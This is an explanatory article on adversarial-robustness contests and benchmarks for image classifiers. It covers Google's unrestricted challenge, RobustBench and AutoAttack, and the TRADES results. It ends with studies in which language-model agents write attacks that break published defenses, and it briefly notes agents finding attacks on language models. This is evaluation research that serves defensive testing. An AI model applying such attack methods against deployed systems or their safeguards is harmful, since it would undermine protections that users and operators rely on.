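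In Google's challenge, defenders would submit a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The model would have to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, but it could abstain on anything an attacker sent. Attackers would receive the model's weights, source code and training code. They could take new photographs, use 3D rendering software, edit images together or generate them with another model (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). A single image of an unambiguous bird that the model labeled a bicycle, or the reverse, would break the defense.

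Brown and colleagues planned the contest as a continuing exchange:

1. A review board would select promising defenses every few weeks and offer a small prize for breaking each one. A team could also put up the prize money for its own defense.
2. Attackers could submit up to ten images a day. The organizers would publish all of the submitted images at the end of each week.
3. Any new defense would have to withstand every adversarial example submitted before it.
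4. The first defense to survive for 90 days after its selection would win half of the total prize pool. The organizers had not yet fixed the amount.

Google's contest set a far stricter standard than the earlier contests. TSAIL's winning defense in 2017 misclassified about one altered image in 20, and modest perturbations to typical photographs could fool the best models in 2018. Any of these models would have lost Google's contest immediately.

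In another respect, though, Google's contest was easier on defenders. A model could refuse to classify any image that looked unusual, whereas the Adversarial Vision Challenge counted a refusal as a failure. A very cautious model might survive by accepting only photographs that closely resembled the clean set, but would be of little use for recognizing birds in unfamiliar settings. A win would have shown that the model could abstain when appropriate, which is valuable in a safety-critical system, but not that it could recognize altered images.

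Ninety days without a successful attack would also have meant much more if many skilled teams had been searching for one than if the prize had attracted only a few.

### The warm-up and the fate of the contest

Before opening the full contest, Google ran a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. One searched for rotations and shifts that made the model misclassify an image. Another, SPSA, estimated gradients from small changes in the model's output probabilities and kept each pixel change within an L-infinity limit. The third, the Boundary Attack, kept the overall change to the image within an L2 limit. The scoreboard reported accuracy at 80% coverage, which excludes the 20% of images on which the model is least confident.

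| Model | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TRADESv2 came from Hongyang Zhang, a member of the Petuum-CMU team, and Xin Li of Lehigh University. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind submitted LLR_ADV_TRAIN, which also scored 100% on clean images and on images with common corruptions. Its name refers to adversarial training with an added penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image. The penalty discourages the bumpy loss that had made Adversarial Logit Pairing look robust because gradient-based attacks could not easily follow it.

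The difference between the two leading entries is small. The Boundary Attack test used only 100 images, so TRADESv2's missing 5% is four or five images.

A perfect score in the warm-up is also much weaker evidence of robustness than a win in the full contest would have been. Brown and colleagues showed this with a trivial defense that added random noise to each image and returned only a hard label, without probabilities. It completely stopped both attacks that used small pixel changes. The noise defeated the Boundary Attack, and the hard labels masked the gradient that SPSA estimates. TRADESv2 and LLR_ADV_TRAIN used more serious methods, but their warm-up scores alone don't show whether they were truly robust or just happened to disable these particular attacks.

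The organizers had promised to start the full contest once someone conclusively beat the warm-up. After the December 2019 entry, they wrote on the project page that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the contest. A copy of the page from November 2025 still had that notice and an invitation to submit warm-up defenses.

There is no clear sign that the contest ever opened, and most likely it never did, though the outdated notice does not prove this. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing of the project's code repository, dates the last code change to September 17, 2020, and names Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, as the owner. Catherine Olsson, one of the organizers, was working there by July 2020, according to a school magazine profile, Collins's *Catherine Olsson ’08* (2020). The contest was supposed to publish new attacks every week,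 so it would probably have left visible traces if it had run for long.

### Two related contests

CAAD 2018 kept the 2017 ban on queries but let attackers change each color value by up to 32 of 255 steps, twice the previous maximum, and gave them less computing time per image. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. For untargeted attacks, they used a network trained to turn any photograph into an adversarial example in one pass. In their tests on 1,000 images, it fooled TSAIL's denoiser every time and iyswim's defense 99.9% of the time. A shortened version of TSAIL's own 2017 attack succeeded only about 70% of the time against each. Because of the larger limit, these figures can't be used to revise the 2017 scores, but they show how much a defense's apparent strength depended on which attacks others had built.

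*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest in which attackers could make large, visible changes to an image as long as it kept its meaning. There were no defending teams, and the organizers chose the models to be attacked. In the final stage, five people judged whether each altered image still showed the same thing and how good it looked. The marks for image quality still favored small perturbations, so the winning team searched for the smallest L-infinity change that would work.

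## What later benchmarks and evaluation standards changed

### The 2019 guidelines

Three months after the contest's results came out, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) set out guidelines for testing defenses. Most published defenses had failed soon after other researchers attacked them, and the guidelines listed the mistakes that had made those defenses look strong. Four of the paper's nine authors, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber, Nicolas Papernot and Alexey Kurakin, had organized the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Two others, Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, had helped design Google's unrestricted contest.

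Carlini and colleagues argued that a test should give the attacker full knowledge of the defense. Cryptographers follow the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, when they assume that an enemy knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret. A defender may likewise keep a small secret, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. The 2018 contest let defenders hide their networks' weights, which fit this description badly because replacing them means training a new network.

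The guidelines also state that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. The implication holds because an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack. The reverse failed in the organizers' follow-up test, where the winning defenses kept only a small part of their advantage under white-box attack.

However, researchers can't try every white-box attack, so in practice they run a few gradient-based ones, which gradient masking can defeat. The checklist therefore recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients and at least one "hard-label" (decision-based) attack. It suggests Brendel's Boundary Attack, among others. If such an attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed, those gradient-based attacks probably have a flaw that the researcher can fix.

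Label-only attacks thus serve mainly as a check on white-box tests, and Carlini and colleagues did not propose them as a replacement. They noted that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, a hundred times the contest's limit, and that these attacks do poorly against randomized models, which the contest did not allow.

The most important requirement in the guidelines is to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense under test. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses. Researchers should ask why a known attack fails on the new defense and change the attack accordingly. Teams in the 2018 contest could do this only partly, because they had to guess how their opponents' models worked.

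The contest and the guidelines share several other ideas. Both judge a defense image by image, using whichever attack works best on each. The guidelines list the median distance to the nearest adversarial example as a common measure of robustness. For transfer attacks, they recommend adversarially trained surrogates and groups of surrogates, both of which the contest's winners had used. But Carlini and colleagues supported the advice on surrogates with papers from 2016 and 2017. The overlap may reflect the same people drawing on the same earlier research, so it is not evidence that the contest shaped the guidelines.

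The guidelines soften the criticism that the 2017 competition's worst-case figures overstate robustness by using a single attack for all images. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, in practice, the strongest single attack often does almost as well as choosing the best attack for each image. This may be less true of the 2017 attacks, because their creators prepared them without access to the defenses and the attacks probably failed on different images.

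### RobustBench

The guidelines help a researcher test one defense thoroughly, but they do not produce scores that are comparable across defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for such comparisons. It gives the attacker white-box access and measures robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. In its main rankings, an attack may change each color value by up to 8 of 255 steps on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the L2 distance to 0.5.

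The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence:

1. A gradient-based attack that adjusts its own step size and tries to increase the model's usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss that compares the logits with one another. Multiplying all logits by a constant does not change this loss, so a model cannot defeat the attack just by producing very large logits.
3. A targeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong label.
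4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to turn into adversarial examples. An image therefore counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The contest applied the same worst-case principle when it took the minimum over five attacks. The result is only an upper bound on the model's robustness.

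Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' reported figures. For one medium-sized CIFAR-10 model, the test took almost 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Repeating it with different random seeds changed the robust accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

RobustBench also accepts only models whose gradients are not generally zero, that give the same output every time for the same image, and that classify without running an optimization procedure on each image. Models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks fail without becoming much more robust. Croce and colleagues cited the trivial noise defense from Google's challenge as an example.

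| | Adversarial Vision Challenge | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Up to 1,000 label queries per photograph | Full, including gradients |
| Measure of robustness | Median smallest L2 distance | Accuracy within a fixed perturbation size |
| Attacks | Five best entries, updated between rounds | Four standard attacks, plus any stronger results from outside |
| Randomness in the model | Only if frozen | Excluded |
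| Zero gradients | No obstacle, since attacks saw only labels | Excluded |
| Optimization for each image | Limited in practice by the 40-millisecond rule | Excluded |
| Memory of earlier images | Excluded | No specific restriction |

The contest dealt with gradient masking by withholding gradients from attackers, whereas RobustBench provides gradients and excludes many of the models that would mask them. Access to gradients allows a much stronger attacker, but the exclusions mean the leaderboard cannot rank every kind of defense. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these restrictions could discourage some lines of research, and said they would lift them if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

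Later benchmarks also gave a reason to distrust rankings that rely on label-only attacks. One leaderboard used RayS, a leading label-only attack, and its robust accuracy figures tended to be too high, even compared with those in the defenses' original papers. The contest's scores may also have overstated robustness. But its best attacks also used surrogate models, so the RayS results don't show how large any error was.

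The fixed perturbation size chosen can also change the ranking. Suppose model A classifies 60% of images correctly when attackers can change each value by 8 steps, but only 30% at 10 steps. Model B classifies 55% correctly at 8 steps and 52% at 10. RobustBench would rank A higher. A median distance score, like the contest's, would rank B higher, because attackers need more than 10 steps to fool B on half the images. A leaderboard with one fixed size does not measure how quickly accuracy falls at larger sizes.

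### The criticism of deadlines

Croce and colleagues criticized the 2017 and 2018 contests because their fixed deadlines meant they captured only the best defenses of their time. The criticism is fair, since a 2019 defense trained with additional unlabeled images reached 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 test, more than six points above the TRADES model from the contest winners' paper. The contest's ranking, final in November 2018, could not include such later results, which a leaderboard can add at any time.

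However, because RobustBench's leaderboard is open-ended and AutoAttack's code is public, developers can keep adjusting a defense until it scores well on those four attacks. The contest's attackers could respond to new defenses between rounds. RobustBench depends on outside researchers to do this, and they have less incentive than competitors trying to win.

RobustBench combined a permanent leaderboard with a strong standard attack that its maintainers could run on every entry. This combination was more distinctive than the permanent format alone, since the Robust Vision Benchmark and Google's planned contest were already open-ended.

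### TRADES under stronger attacks

TRADES, the training method behind the contest's winning defense, shows how a defense's reported robustness can change as attacks improve. Its developers, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, released a CIFAR-10 model and invited others to attack it. Their repository lists the results for attacks that change each color value by at most 0.031, about 8 of 255 steps. The model classifies 84.92% of clean images correctly.

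| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' 20-step gradient attack | 56.61% |
| Same attack with 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, the strongest attack listed (December 2020) | 52.92% |

The original figure was too high by at least 3.7 percentage points. Running the attack for 50 times as many steps revealed very little of this error, whereas more steps exposed most of the weakness in Adversarial Logit Pairing. One check in the 2019 guidelines is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves. The developers' attack would probably have passed this check, and researchers needed different attacks to find the adversarial examples it missed.

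The list also shows that an unsuitable attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Under the weakest attack, the same model appeared to have 81.58% robust accuracy. Several of the weakest attacks were probably designed to minimize L2 distance, so they made poor use of the change allowed to each value.

A second released model, for MNIST digits, had a mild form of the problem that the guidelines describe. The developers' 1,000-step gradient attack left it with 95.60% robust accuracy, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced this to 92.58%. A black-box attack should not beat a good white-box one. Later gradient-based attacks reached almost the same result as Square Attack, so the model's gradients were usable, but the original attack had used them poorly.

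These tests support TRADES as a training method. Its lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost six points above the 47.04% for standard adversarial training in the original comparison, and a stronger attack could only have lowered that baseline. The loss of 3.7 points is also small compared with the collapse of many other defenses.

These later results do not show how robust the contest entry was, because that entry combined three networks, worked on Tiny ImageNet and was scored on L2 distance. Stronger attacks might have reduced its score by a larger or smaller proportion.

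RobustBench, maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also includes a model trained with DDN, the method behind JeromeR's third-placed defense. On the project page, this model has 66.44% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5 and ranks 19th of 20 robust models. The TRADES model ranks 64th of 75 in the main CIFAR-10 list. These low rankings partly reflect larger networks and additional training data in later entries. Croce and colleagues noted in their paper that the best entries were still variants of standard adversarial training or TRADES, so the approach chosen by the contest's winners remained in use.

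### Can a standard test replace an adaptive one?

Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry challenged the idea of a standard test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defense.

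Croce and colleagues accepted that some defenses need this kind of attention. They therefore excluded the types of model on which standard attacks most often fail, and looked for warning signs in the rest. One entry had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, but Square Attack, unusually, found many adversarial examples that the three gradient-based attacks had missed. When the maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

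AutoAttack now automatically gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the other attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points. This check is based on the 2019 guidelines' advice about black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones. It can catch a defense that blocks gradients but remains vulnerable to Square Attack, though not one that defeats all four attacks. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defense.

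The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a fixed set of attacks is unreliable for new and unusual defenses, while Croce and colleagues claim only that it is accurate for most models that meet their restrictions. The TRADES result supports this narrower claim, since the strongest listed attack lowered AutoAttack's estimate by only 0.16 points. A good AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of robustness when a defense is built on a new principle, so researchers still need to design an attack for that defense.

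Peter Lorenz and colleagues raised a different objection in 2021, that the perturbations in RobustBench's tests are unrealistically easy to detect. An operator could use a detector to reject such images before they reached the classifier. This limits what can be concluded from the benchmark about complete systems, but it does not make the robustness figures too high, because a model that resists every change of up to 8 steps also resists every change of up to 4. The detector would also need an adaptive test, because an attacker who knew about it could try to evade it. Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017.

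### Robust accuracy in 2026

In May 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench's project page had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy. Attacks can therefore change a correct label to a wrong one on about 20% of images, compared with 32% for the TRADES model. The top ImageNet model had 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy against perturbations half as large. An ordinary network without adversarial training has 0% robust accuracy on both datasets.

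The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, counted 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, published from 2018 to 2024. The absence of newer models may mean progress has slowed, or just that fewer researchers are submitting their work.

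Limited computing power still hinders thorough testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images because there weren't enough resources for the full set. Its overall accuracy figures were about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's.

### AI agents that test defenses

AI systems may greatly reduce the effort adaptive testing takes. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language model agents that can write and run code could break published image defenses. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 research papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed perturbation limit. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images.

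In the March 2025 preprint, the best single agent broke 21% of the real-world defenses. In July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *AutoAdvExBench*, which included newer models. The best one it mentions, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. Several agents together broke 37% of the real-world defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these figures do not show what current agents can do.

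The low real-world scores did not mean that the unbroken defenses were secure. In the preprint's tests, agents failed on all 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Some other defenses may have survived because they were robust. For example, the TRADES model's accuracy under the strongest attack listed in its repository is 52.92%, well above half of its clean accuracy, so it would not count as broken.

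The successes also call for some caution, because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses, and the language models' training data might have included those attacks. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this helped much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also warned that they had sometimes used simplified or poorly tuned versions of a defense, so an agent's success does not prove that the original method fails.

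These results weaken the conclusion of the 2020 paper, also co-written by Tramèr and Carlini, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The 2020 paper's evidence against a fixed set of attacks still holds, but an agent can read each defense's code and write an attack specific to it. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had also discovered attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

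Agents could help most with the shortage of independent tests. The 2019 guidelines estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one other paper re-examined earlier defenses. In the March 2025 experiments, an agent's attempt to break one defense cost about $0.50 to $4. At that price, a leaderboard could run a tailored attack on every new entry in addition to its standard test. A successful attack would expose a weakness that anyone could verify, but a failed one would be weak evidence of robustness unless the agent had already broken similar defenses.
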